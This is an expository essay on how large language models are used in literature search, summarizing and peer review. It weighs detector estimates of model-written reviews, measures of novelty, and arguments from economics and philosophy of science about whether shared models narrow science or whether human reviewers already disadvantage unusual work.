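# Language models in literature review and peer review, and the risk to new ideas in science

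## How papers are found and judged, and where language models take part

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference publishes it, or a grant proposal before a funder pays for the project. Large language models are programs trained on enormous quantities of text to produce text. Researchers now use them to find relevant papers, summarize what is known in a field, and help with reviews, sometimes to write the whole review. Some critics fear that science will become more uniform if most researchers depend on the same few models, and that unconventional work will suffer. Others answer that human reviewers have never treated unconventional work well and that it might fare better with a model. Still others blame the pressure to publish and the large number of papers more than the models.

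### From literature search to citation

A research project usually begins with a literature search, in which the researchers look for earlier work on their question. They read some of it and later cite what is relevant in their paper. When the draft is ready, they submit it to a journal or conference.

A journal editor decides whether a manuscript deserves review, sends it to perhaps two or three specialists, and weighs their written comments. The authors then revise the manuscript, and the reviewers read it again. The process can take a year. Most journals keep the reviews private.

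In machine learning, by contrast, a conference paper is the final publication, not a sketch of work in progress. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, note that computer scientists often rate conferences as highly as journals, or higher. The conference handles thousands of papers at once, on one schedule. The author guidelines of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, show the usual order of events. Reviewers first bid on the abstracts they would like to handle, then write reviews made up of a few text fields (summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions) and a numerical score. The reviews of one paper together form its review panel. ICLR posts the reviews without the reviewers' names on OpenReview, a public website, where the authors reply and may revise the paper. The reviewers then confer in private with an area chair, a researcher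 who oversees a batch of papers and recommends a decision on each. Senior area chairs help with borderline papers, and program chairs run the whole process. At ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, Kim and colleagues counted 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs, 251 senior area chairs and four program chairs for 24,661 submissions.

Reviewers at ICLR are not shown the authors' names, but they may be able to find them, because authors may post the same paper under their own names on a preprint server during the review. After the decisions, ICLR reveals who wrote each submission and keeps rejected papers online with their reviews. This is why so much of the evidence on model-written reviews comes from ICLR. Most journals, if they publish reviews at all, publish only those of accepted papers, so outsiders cannot see the reviews of rejected papers, which matter most for understanding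 how unconventional work fares.

ICLR (2026) reported in its retrospective that 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews for the 2026 conference. Of 19,525 submissions, the chairs rejected 779 without review for breaking the rules, authors withdrew 5,042, and 5,355 were accepted. That is 27.4% of all submissions, or 39% of those that reached a decision. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) collected 40,559 papers from ICLR 2027 with at least three reviews each, about twice the 19,461 from the year before, and the average number of reviews for such a paper fell from 3.9 to 3.1. Many reviewers take part because ICLR requires it. Nearly every submission must supply at least one qualified author who reviews at least three papers, and anyone with three submissions must review six.

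The program chairs of ICLR, explaining their submission policies for 2027, say that papers are judged on correctness and significance. A paper is correct if convincing evidence accompanies its main claims, and significant if its finding is new, unexpected and important. The chairs regard correctness as mostly objective, though laborious to check, and significance as "entirely subjective", a matter of a community's collective taste. An unusual paper is at greater risk when judged on significance, because its readers have less to compare it with.

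After a paper is published, other researchers may cite it. Citation counts influence hiring and grants, and many search tools rank results by them, so they also affect which papers later researchers find.

### Three uses of language models

The first use is searching for papers and choosing references. A researcher describes a topic, and a model, often with a search engine attached, returns a shortlist or drafts the related-work paragraph with citations. Some authors clearly do not check the result. The chairs of ICLR found many 2026 submissions that cited documents that do not exist, and rejected the papers once at least three people had confirmed the fault. Checking that each reference exists easily catches invented ones, but it does not show when a model has offered the same predictable papers to everybody who asks.

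The second use is summarizing. A model condenses one long paper, or reports what a field has established, and the reader may never open the originals. Reviewers also use models this way. Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers and chairs after ICML 2026, and 1,486 responded. Reviewers most often reported using models to polish their own text (73.8%), understand the paper (66.5%) and go through related work (37.5%). The survey accompanied an experiment that banned some reviewers from using models and allowed others limited use. Respondents chose to answer and came from one conference in the field that builds these systems, so the figures are weak evidence about chemists or historians.

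The third use is writing reviews, which ranges from correcting grammar to handing the model the whole task. A review is model-assisted if a person used a model to understand the paper, search or polish wording, and model-written if a language model generated most of the text. Conferences have also begun to supply model reviews themselves. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, describe the largest such deployment, in which the 2026 AAAI conference added one labelled model review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

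Authors can also get a model's criticism of a paper before it goes to reviewers. In September 2026 ICLR gave authors access to a Google tool that comments on drafts (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*). Reviewers never see this feedback. When ICML offered the tool, 31% of the responding authors with experimental results said it had prompted them to run new experiments. So a paper that gets only human reviews may already have been revised to address a model's objections.

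### How many reviews come from models

The best-known figure for generated peer reviews comes from Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting generated text. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran the company's EditLens detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026, written in autumn 2025. EditLens sorts texts into five classes, from fully human through light, medium and heavy AI editing to fully generated. It classed 15,899 reviews as fully generated, or 21% of the total. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which reused these labels, gives that total as 75,800. EditLens found some sign of a model's involvement in more than half of the reviews.

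Newer figures conflict with one another. Gusev applied two other detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, to conference and journal reviews. Here, a flagged review is one that a detector marks as generated or edited by a model, though the detector may be wrong.

| Reviews | MELD flag rate | GigaCheck flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ICLR 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% |
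| ICLR 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| ICLR 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |
| ICML 2026, accepted papers | 51.5% | 30.2% |
| PLOS journals, 2024–26 | 31.4% | 22.9% |
| F1000 journals, 2024–26 | 29.3% | 22.5% |
| Copernicus journals, 2024–26 | 21.3% | 6.9% |

The reviews for ICLR 2023 were due before ChatGPT came out, which explains why the first row is near zero. Both detectors then show a steep rise up to 2025. After that, the share of flagged reviews has more than tripled in two years according to one detector and has hardly changed according to the other.

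### What a detector can show

A detector is a classifier trained on many human-written and model-written texts to tell the two apart by their patterns of wording. It gives each new text a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text is flagged. Gusev set each detector's threshold so that only one in a thousand of 110,080 reviews from before 2023 scored above it.

False alarms on unaided human writing are therefore rare. Pangram's own control run on reviews from 2022 supports this, since Emi found that none were classed as fully generated. That is a vendor's result, but NeurIPS (2026), a third large machine learning conference, cites internal and external audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, Pangram would have flagged only about 76 of the 75,800 ICLR reviews if people had written them all unaided, but it flagged nearly 16,000.

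Detectors have trouble with texts that mix human and model writing. Gusev had a model polish 2,100 old human reviews while keeping every point, and MELD flagged 39.5% of them, while GigaCheck flagged 7.7%. Of 5,000 reviews that five models had written from the paper alone, MELD flagged all and GigaCheck only 65.6%. MELD's 62.7% for ICLR 2027 therefore includes both people who had a model write their review and people who used one to improve their English. Comparing it with Pangram's 21% would wrongly suggest that the share had tripled in a year. For ICLR 2026, where all three detectors have figures, MELD's 44.6% falls between Pangram's figures for fully generated reviews and for reviews with any model involvement, roughly as expected.

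Growth in polishing and partial use may explain why GigaCheck's rate has stayed flat. Newer models might instead write in ways that GigaCheck misses, but this seems less likely because it flagged 99 of 100 test reviews from each of two current models. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows limited help with writing if reviewers disclose it and also submit their own original text.

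Detectors can't show whose judgment a review contains. A review will probably pass as human if the reviewer asks a model for a paper's three worst faults and types them out in plain prose, while a reviewer who checks the proofs carefully can be flagged for letting a model tidy the notes. As indirect evidence about judgment, Emi found that reviews with more model text gave higher scores on average, and concluded that reviewers were relying on models for the verdict as well as the wording. That may be true of many of them, but the comparison doesn't control for the paper or the reviewer, and people in a hurry may be more generous whether or not they use a model.

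The ICLR chairs were similarly cautious with detectors in 2026. They ran two on every review and told area chairs only about reviews that both had marked as entirely generated, which the area chairs were to weigh as one sign of quality among others. Detectors are easier to use for research than for discipline, because a detector that is wrong about many individual reviews can still distinguish two large groups that differ on average. Most studies of model-written reviews rely on this.

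### Three meanings of novelty

Whether models disadvantage new ideas depends on what "new" means, and researchers measure at least three different things under that name.

One measure of a paper's novelty, called atypicality, is how unusual its combination of sources is. An analyst takes each pair of journals in the paper's reference list and compares how often the two are cited together across the literature with how often they would be by chance. A paper that cites both a botany journal and a monetary economics journal scores high.

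Topic novelty is the distance between a paper's subject and that of the most similar earlier paper. To compute it, a program turns each title and abstract into a text embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar content lie close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the nearest earlier paper has a similarity of 0.92, the new paper's topic novelty is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. Embeddings reflect both wording and content, as Baumann and colleagues point out, so the embeddings of two papers can move closer together merely because the same language model edited both.

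The disruption index concerns what happens afterwards: do later authors cite the new work in place of its predecessors, or together with them? Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite only the work, *b* the number that cite both the work and something in its reference list, and *c* the number that cite only the references. Then

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

With 30, 10 and 10 papers, D = (30 − 10) / 50 = 0.4. D reaches its maximum of 1 when every later paper cites the work but none of its references, and its minimum of −1 when every later paper cites both. A large *c* means that the field has carried on as before, and it brings D closer to zero.

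A paper can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, give the example of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundations of the modern computer. Its seven references were to Gödel, Church (twice), Kleene and three standard textbooks. Any young logician of the time would have cited the same people, so the paper's atypicality is low, but Turing replaced their account of computation with a different one. Across 41 million papers from 1965 to 2024, Li and colleagues found that atypicality and disruption are negatively correlated. Their explanation is that a combination of distant ideas seldom does the same job as any one of its parts. A microwave oven with a television inside would be novel, but it wouldn't replace either appliance. Later authors who use such a combination also have reason to cite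 the work it draws on, which raises *b*.

Topic novelty, measured by embedding distance, is also different from whether a paper displaces earlier work. A refutation of a famous theorem may end a line of research, yet its embedding distance from the theorem is tiny because the two share most of their vocabulary. The first study of an obscure crop disease by a routine method is far from all earlier papers, even though it doesn't displace any of them.

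The disruption index also cannot score this year's submissions, because it needs citations and new papers have none. Even for older papers, it works poorly when citations are sparse. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, computed it for 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, counting only citations among those papers. Only 35% received a score, and the scores bunched near 0 and near 1. An alternative measure gives each paper two embeddings, one for the research behind it and one for the research that follows, and calculates the distance between them. This measure was much better than the index at identifying the most-cited 2% of papers, though highly cited papers are not necessarily disruptive.

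The other weakness is that the index depends on how later authors choose their references, which language models may be changing. In the earlier example with counts of 30, 10 and 10, if a model led ten of the 30 authors who cited only the new work to add a famous predecessor, the counts would become 20, 20 and 10. The index would drop from 0.4 to zero, although nobody's ideas had changed.

### Less variety, or worse treatment

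Language models might hold back new ideas in two ways. They might cause homogenization, a fall in the variety of texts, judgments or topics across many people or papers, which can't be detected from a single review. They might also give an unusual paper a lower score, fewer citations or a less faithful summary than a conventional paper of equal merit.

Uniform reviews and bias against unusual papers need not go together. If every reviewer at a conference used the same model, and that model favored unusual ideas, the reviews would be alike but unusual papers would benefit. Reviews from ten different models would stay varied, but unusual papers would still be at a disadvantage if each model took off a point for an unfamiliar topic.

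Fame also affects how papers are judged. The Matthew effect is the tendency of well-known papers and researchers to gain more recognition because they are already well known, and it builds up over years of citations. Prestige bias is the tendency to rate the same work more highly when it comes from a famous author or institution, and it can affect a single review. Neither effect penalizes novelty in itself. A strange idea from a famous laboratory may do well under both, but an unknown author with the same idea has to overcome both its strangeness and their own obscurity.

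## The view that shared models will narrow science

The best-known version of the fear that shared models will narrow science comes from an anthropologist and a psychologist, Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They collected papers in which scientists proposed uses for AI and sorted the proposals into four roles, two of which concern the literature. An "Oracle" searches and summarizes published work, and an "Arbiter" judges research by screening manuscripts, writing reviews or predicting which findings will hold up. Scientists want these tools because there is too much to read and human readers have biases. Messeri and Crockett take the potential benefits seriously, but they worry about what happens once everyone adopts the tools.

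### Monocultures and illusions

In farming, a monoculture is a single crop planted across a whole field. It is efficient, but one pest can destroy the whole crop. Messeri and Crockett say a "monoculture of knowing" arises in science when one way of asking and answering questions crowds out the others. They give an example from outside AI, in which social scientists moved their studies online and questionnaires became more common than observations of behavior. This happened because questionnaires are easy to put online, and it didn't require anyone to believe they gave better evidence. AI tools could similarly favor what researchers can turn into numbers and predictions over questions that depend on local detail.

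In a "monoculture of knowers", a single standpoint replaces many. Human reviewers differ in training, career stage and background, so they notice different faults. A model also has a standpoint, which comes from its training data and developers, but people easily mistake the model for neutral. Messeri and Crockett call this the illusion of objectivity.

Messeri and Crockett also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth. A researcher who asks a model for open problems in a field might get a list of forty that looks varied, but can't see the problems the model would never suggest. A third illusion, of explanatory depth, is an older idea from psychology that people overrate how well they understand things. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people who had looked up explanations online mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and others in which students overestimated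 what they knew after answering test questions with AI help.

Those experiments concern individuals. Messeri and Crockett argue that a whole field can overrate its understanding as a person does, but they did not measure any narrowing themselves. Their argument doesn't assume that the models are bad. They think better models might make things worse, because people would trust them more. Making every user competent would not be enough to prevent the problem, since competent users also publish more with the tools and so spread the same approach.

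In *After science*, University of Chicago sociologist James Evans and his coauthor Duede argue that the human ability to control nature is beginning to outpace human understanding of it. In the past, curiosity led people to seek understanding, which often brought more control. If algorithms provide control without understanding, scientists may lose some of the curiosity that leads them to new questions and methods. According to the University of Chicago, Evans also warns in the article that AI's efficiency could create methodological monocultures, in which science settles too early on established paradigms. Evans and others have since reported in *Nature* that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics, a pattern that the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* describes as "collective hill-climbing".

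Understanding also has a practical use. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that a community needs understanding to notice and correct failures, including failures of the systems it relies on. If researchers in a field could no longer explain their results, they would have trouble discovering that the tool they shared was wrong.

Agreement can mislead in a similar way even without AI. In *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, Duede and Evans (2024) argue that scientists who share data, methods and collaborators trust one another more, while their agreement becomes weaker evidence. Four favorable opinions provide little more evidence than one if all four people learned the answer from the same source.

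### Four venues and one judge

An unusual paper may suffer because its judges are biased against it, or merely because they all judge alike. To isolate the second effect, suppose such a paper has a 30% chance of acceptance at each of four venues, and its author submits it to them one after another. If the venues judge independently, the chance that one of them accepts it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If all four rely on one shared judgment, the chance is only 30%, because every venue makes the same decision. If they share a judgment on half of such papers and judge the other half independently, the chance averages 53%.

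Each venue still accepts 30% of such papers on average, so an audit of any single venue would find nothing wrong.

If the venues stay independent but become biased, so that the paper's chance at each falls from 30% to 20%, it still has a 59% chance of getting in somewhere. In this example, sharing one unbiased judge reduces the paper's chances more than a fairly strong bias across four separate judges. If the venues share a judge that is also biased, the chance is 20%.

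Sharing a judge also does the most harm to papers that divide their readers, because they depend most on a second opinion. A solid conventional paper with a 70% chance at each venue would be accepted somewhere 99% of the time if the venues judged independently and 70% of the time if they shared a judge. Sharing a judge cuts its chances by less than a third, but cuts the unusual paper's by about 60%.

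Second opinions also help weak papers. A weak paper with a 10% chance at each venue gets in somewhere 34% of the time when judgments are independent, against 10% with a shared judge. Out of 100 good unusual papers and 100 weak ones, independent venues would publish 76 good papers and 34 weak ones, and venues with a shared judge would publish 30 and 10. With a shared judge, a slightly larger share of the published papers is good (75%, against 69%), but 46 fewer good papers are published.

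Whether that tradeoff is a bad one depends on the field. Mathematicians lose little by ignoring a weak paper, but doctors who act on one may harm patients. Rejection also hides a paper less than it used to, since authors can post preprints. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* criticizes AI search and summaries, but it also accepts that science needs filters against unreliable claims and says the trouble starts when those filters are opaque and automated.

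The calculation overstates the independence of human reviewers, who share teachers and tastes. It also leaves out the fact that venues have places to fill. If all four venues wanted the same few papers, there would not be enough to go around, and they would have to lower their standards and accept some of the rejected papers. Predicting the result requires a model in which the judges compete.

### How a more accurate judge can make worse choices

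Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared judge can be worse overall than the separate judges it replaces, even when it is more accurate than each of them. They wrote about firms hiring job applicants, but the result also applies to journals choosing papers.

Two journals are choosing from several papers whose true values neither journal knows. Each journal can rank the papers with its own editor or with a model available to both. The model's ranking is more accurate than an editor's, but both contain errors. The two editors err independently, whereas two journals that use the model receive the same ranking, with the same errors. The journals then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked paper still available. The total value of the chosen papers measures how well the system has done.

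The journal that chooses first does best with the model, but the journal that chooses second may do better with its own editor. If both use the model, the second journal gets the paper that the model ranked second. If the second journal uses its own editor, it gets the editor's favorite among the remaining papers. This is often the editor's first choice overall, because the model ranked a different paper first, and an editor's first choice is usually better than a second choice. Similarly, a committee hiring two people from one pool may do better to meet again the day after the first hire and rank the remaining candidates afresh than to take the runner-up from its first list.

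In symbols, let π and σ be two independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the true values of the papers that π puts first and second. Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition for preferring independence is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

The first condition is that when two rankings disagree about first place, the top paper in either one is still better on average than the paper below it. The second condition is that the second journal does better when the first journal used a less accurate ranking, because the first journal then leaves more good papers behind. When both conditions hold, for any level of editorial accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate model that each journal will adopt whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both kept their editors.

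An example with three papers, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, illustrates this. In the example, rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which each pair of papers in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely. Each such pair halves the probability for the editors and divides it by 2.15 for the shared model. An editor then puts the best paper first 57% of the time, and the shared model does so 59% of the time. The table gives the average value of the paper a journal obtains.

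| The journal uses | The other journal uses its editor | The other journal uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own editor | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| The shared model | 0.636 | 0.617 |

In each column, a journal gains by switching to the model. So both switch, and each gets 0.617 instead of the 0.621 it would have had if both had kept their editors. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey because each driver has reason to take it.

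The loss here is under 1%. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples it is about 4%. Sharing makes no difference under the Plackett-Luce model, a common way of generating ranking errors. Under another error model with 15 candidates, a firm that chooses second can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. If the shared model is much more accurate than the editors, the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of independence. The theorem shows that a more accurate judge can lower overall quality, but nobody has shown that this has happened in peer review.

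Five years later, Robert Kleinberg (not the Kleinberg of the original paper) and two colleagues published a reassuring reply, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026). They proved that when everyone chooses advice selfishly, the total value is always at least half of the best achievable, for any number of firms and sources of advice. Typical losses should be smaller than this worst case, though a guarantee of half would be little comfort to a scientific field.

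Kleinberg and colleagues' proof assumes that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. They show that if a source can violate this assumption without limit, the guarantee no longer holds and there is no bound on the loss. A language model that regularly ranked excellent unusual papers below mediocre familiar ones would violate it. In their analysis, a shared judge therefore does limited harm if its errors are random, and the serious danger comes from a shared judge that errs consistently in one direction.

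The results from these models of hiring apply better to journals than to literature search. A paper can appear in only one journal, so the second journal must choose from what is left, but any number of authors can cite the same paper. If language models make everyone cite the same work, the harm is that other work is neglected, which the hiring models don't describe.

### Why a field wants some people on the losing side

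Philosophers of science worked on a related problem long before language models. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined the chemists of 1787 choosing between the old phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. One morning, the evidence slightly favors phlogiston. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that shifts the degrees of support to 0.49 for phlogiston and 0.51 for his own theory. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all switch sides as soon as the news reaches them, and nobody is left working on a theory with almost an even chance of being right.

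Each chemist's choice is sensible, but together their choices make a discovery less likely. Suppose there are ten chemists, one of the two theories is true, and each chemist working on the true theory has a 20% chance of making the decisive discovery. If all ten work on the favorite, which has a 51% chance of being true, the chance of a discovery is 0.51 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 46%. If they split five and five, it is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, because five people are working on the true theory whichever one it is. The last few chemists on the more popular theory add little to the chance of a discovery and would be more useful working on the other.

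Kitcher argued that a community can get some scientists to work on the less likely theory because they want credit as well as truth, and a crowded project offers each of them less credit. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) builds on this idea to explain why science gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. A chemist who joins nine others working on the most likely theory will probably not be first, so a less likely theory with few competitors becomes more attractive.

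Other philosophers doubt that the incentive works as well as claimed. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg recalls that he and Ryan Muldoon criticized both accounts because small changes to two assumptions can upset their results. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Strevens's defense assumes findings will replicate, when evidence suggests that many don't. But the case for variety doesn't depend on Strevens's mechanism. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Weisberg and Muldoon simulated scientists searching among research approaches of differing value. Mavericks, who avoid what others have already tried, made the followers around them more productive, and a mixture of the two types was ideal in many research domains.

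Researchers who read the same literature often disagree about which approach is more promising, so they work on different ones without trying to be different. Shared language models could remove this source of variety. If researchers all take their estimate from the same model, only deliberate contrarians will work on the less favored approach. Shared models don't remove the incentive to be first, so a researcher who learns from a model that everyone is working on one approach may still choose another.

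### When slower communication helps

In network models published in 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how news of results affects this kind of variety. Scientists in the models choose between an established treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each scientist uses the treatment they currently believe is better, sees how it performs, and shares the results with connected colleagues. Everyone then updates their beliefs, and the process repeats.

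If the new treatment does badly in its first trials by chance and every scientist hears the results at once, they may all abandon it. Nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake, so it becomes permanent. When each scientist hears from only a few neighbors, some keep testing because the bad news hasn't reached them, and their later results can persuade the others to try the treatment again. Zollman found that sparsely connected communities settled on the better treatment more often, but took longer.

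Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study of stomach tissue found no bacteria, and most researchers gave up the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied in 2017 by running the model over a much wider range of settings. They found that slower communication helps only in the part of that range where the problem is hard because the new treatment is barely better than the old, the community is small, or each trial yields little data. Elsewhere, a well-connected community almost always finds the truth, and does so sooner. This rules out a general recommendation that scientists communicate less. The concern about unconventional ideas may remain, though, because a new idea with few supporters, scarce data and a small apparent advantage falls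 within the range where Zollman's effect still holds. It is unknown how many real research problems fall within that range.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to test Messeri and Crockett's worry. In the main runs, 100 research teams each look for the best combination of 20 yes-or-no decisions. AI can advise on the ten computational decisions, such as how to analyze the data, but not on the other ten, such as how to design a study with patients. The value of each decision depends on nine others, and each team has the expertise to change only ten of the 20 by itself. In each round a team may copy a more successful neighbor, try changing one decision, or ask the AI, which returns the computational choices of the best team so far. The team adopts a change only if its own results improve.

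The uniform advice reduced the variety of strategies by 25% on average, but this did not always do harm. When at least 80% of the dependencies lay within either the computational half or the other half, teams could solve the two almost separately, and low or moderate use of the AI improved the final results. When 70% or less did, the AI brought little or no benefit, and heavy use made the results worse. What worked for the leading team often did not suit a team with different patients or laboratory methods, and a team could not explore during the rounds it spent finding this out.

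Teams with broad expertise, able to change 15 decisions by themselves, made faster early progress with the AI but often ended up worse off than similar teams without it. Teams able to change only five kept a small gain. An assessment made soon after adoption would therefore have overstated the AI's benefit to the strongest teams.

Fazelpour and colleagues also tried two remedies. In one, the AI picked at random from the top tenth of teams instead of always recommending the best, but this helped only where the two halves were largely separable. In the other, the AI recommended the single computational change that would help each team most, given the team's other decisions. This improved results over a much wider range of conditions, and at low rates of use it preserved or slightly increased variety. This AI was far better than any real adviser because its recommendations were based on the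 exact effect of every change, but a version that sometimes made mistakes showed the same general pattern.

Real language models fall somewhere between the uniform adviser and the personal one. A researcher who describes a project in detail may get advice that fits it, while one who asks which papers matter in a field will probably get much the same list as everyone else. The simulation gives critics a reason to worry about uniform advice rather than about AI in general.

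### What the view needs to be true

One empirical assumption behind the argument for narrowing is that models' judgments are correlated, even across companies. In 2025 Elliot Kim and three co-authors compared the answers of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. So a conference can't make its judgments independent just by using models from several companies.

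Baumann and colleagues found similar evidence in peer review, where model reviews were more alike than human ones. Their model reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. If all of that 0.49 came from shared error, the average of four model scores would be about as informative as 1.6 independent scores. Some of the correlation presumably reflects real differences in quality that both models noticed, so the loss of information is smaller than this.

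The critics' argument also depends on the models being biased against unusual work. The four-venue example shows that unusual papers can fare worse without this bias, but Kleinberg and colleagues' result suggests that the largest losses require it. Correlation between models is not evidence of bias. Testing for it would require comparing how models and people treat unusual and conventional papers of similar quality.

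Finally, the view requires that a large part of science depend on a few models for its judgments. The share of flagged reviews doesn't settle whether it does, since that share includes reviews that a model only polished. Partial dependence also does less harm than one might expect. If each of the four venues independently had a 50% chance of relying on the shared judgment, at least one would still accept the unusual paper 63% of the time. A few editors who judge for themselves can accept many of the papers that a shared judge would reject, provided that authors can still find those editors.

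## The view that human review is the greater barrier and models can lower it

In the four-venue example, a good unusual paper had a 30% chance of acceptance at each venue, and a solid conventional paper had a 70% chance. These figures were illustrative, but many scientists believe that such a gap exists and that human reviewers created it long before there were language models. If they are right, comparing models with a panel of independent, open-minded experts is misleading, because few unusual papers are reviewed by such a panel.

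*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) collects some of the complaints that review discourages new ideas. Raynard Kington, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, said that the agency's funding system "probably provides disincentives to funding really transformative research". *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, for being "too removed from reality". Such stories don't show how often reviewers reject good, unusual work, because people rarely retell the cases in which reviewers were right to reject a strange paper.

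### How medical researchers scored novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied the problem in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 proposals of about six pages each for research on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 evaluators, all researchers from the school, scored 15 randomly assigned proposals for likely impact on a scale of 1 to 10, giving 2,130 scores in total. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was reading it.

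To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with keywords from a standard medical vocabulary. The novelty score depended on the share of keyword pairs that had not appeared together in any earlier paper in PubMed, a large database of life-science research. A proposal with 12 keywords, about the average, has 66 pairs, so if 11 were new, the share would be one in six.

The most novel fifth of the proposals received clearly lower scores. Below that level, a little more novelty raised a proposal's score. A straight line fitted to all the data puts the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel one, about one standard deviation of the scores.

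Boudreau and colleagues could assign evaluators at random, but they could not randomize novelty. They had to adjust for topic, length, the author's publication record and other features, and had the data to do so for only 689 of the scores. They also concede that very novel proposals may be worse on average. Nobody knew the true quality of any proposal, so the evaluators may have been right to give the novel ones lower scores.

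Rivalry doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Evaluators protecting their own work should have been hardest on novel proposals close to it, but Boudreau and colleagues found no such pattern. Evaluators whose specialty was closest to a proposal scored it about 1.1 points lower than the most distant evaluators did, whether the proposal was familiar or novel. Boudreau and colleagues think it more likely that specialists notice more faults, and that everyone misreads a very new idea by fitting it to what they already know.

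A low score can end a project. According to earlier research that Boudreau and colleagues cite, applicants abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the line of research behind them.

### What happens to rejected and slow-starting papers

Reviewers' judgment can be checked against a paper's later citations, but these accumulate slowly. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a large analysis of published papers in which novel work appeared in less prominent journals and took longer to collect citations. In their own sample, novel papers had slightly more citations after one year, so novel work isn't always recognized late, but when it is, people who judge it by early citations will undervalue it.

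*The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011) followed 507 submissions to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. The journal rejected 331 of them, and other journals published 243 of those. Over three years, accepted papers had a relative citation rate of 1.6, against 1.1 for the rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, so the editors chose better than chance. But three years is a short time for papers that gain citations slowly, and an average can hide a few rejected papers that later became influential. Citations also can't measure the quality of the 88 rejected papers that no other journal published.

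### Journals that preferred novelty

Teplitskiy and colleagues found no general bias against novelty in review files from 49 journals. Their sample contained 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submitted to 47 journals in the physical sciences. They measured each manuscript's novelty by the most unusual pairs of journals in its reference list.

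The journals accepted 32% of the manuscripts in the sample. After adjustment for other features of the papers, the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. This preference for novelty came mostly from editors, while reviewers were roughly neutral. Among papers that reviewers at *Cell* had liked equally, the editors' acceptance rate was 18.1 points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel.

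Conventional papers also did well. Teplitskiy and colleagues scored conventionality by the typical pair of journals in a paper's reference list, so a paper could be both novel and conventional if it made one surprising connection within a familiar literature. The acceptance rate for the most conventional fifth of papers was 19.9 percentage points higher than for the least conventional fifth, a much larger gap than for novelty. Papers that cited an unusually wide range of journals did worse. An author therefore had better prospects with one odd idea in a recognizable setting than with a paper that looked unfamiliar throughout. The pattern was somewhat similar in the grant competition, where some novelty helped but a great deal hurt.

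The remaining disagreement may arise because people judge the work at different stages. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a theoretical model by Gross and Bergstrom, in which evaluators value surprising findings but are reasonably skeptical of them. Results in a finished paper can change their minds, but a grant applicant can only promise results. So the same fair-minded evaluators could reject a novel proposal and later welcome the resulting paper if someone else funded the work.

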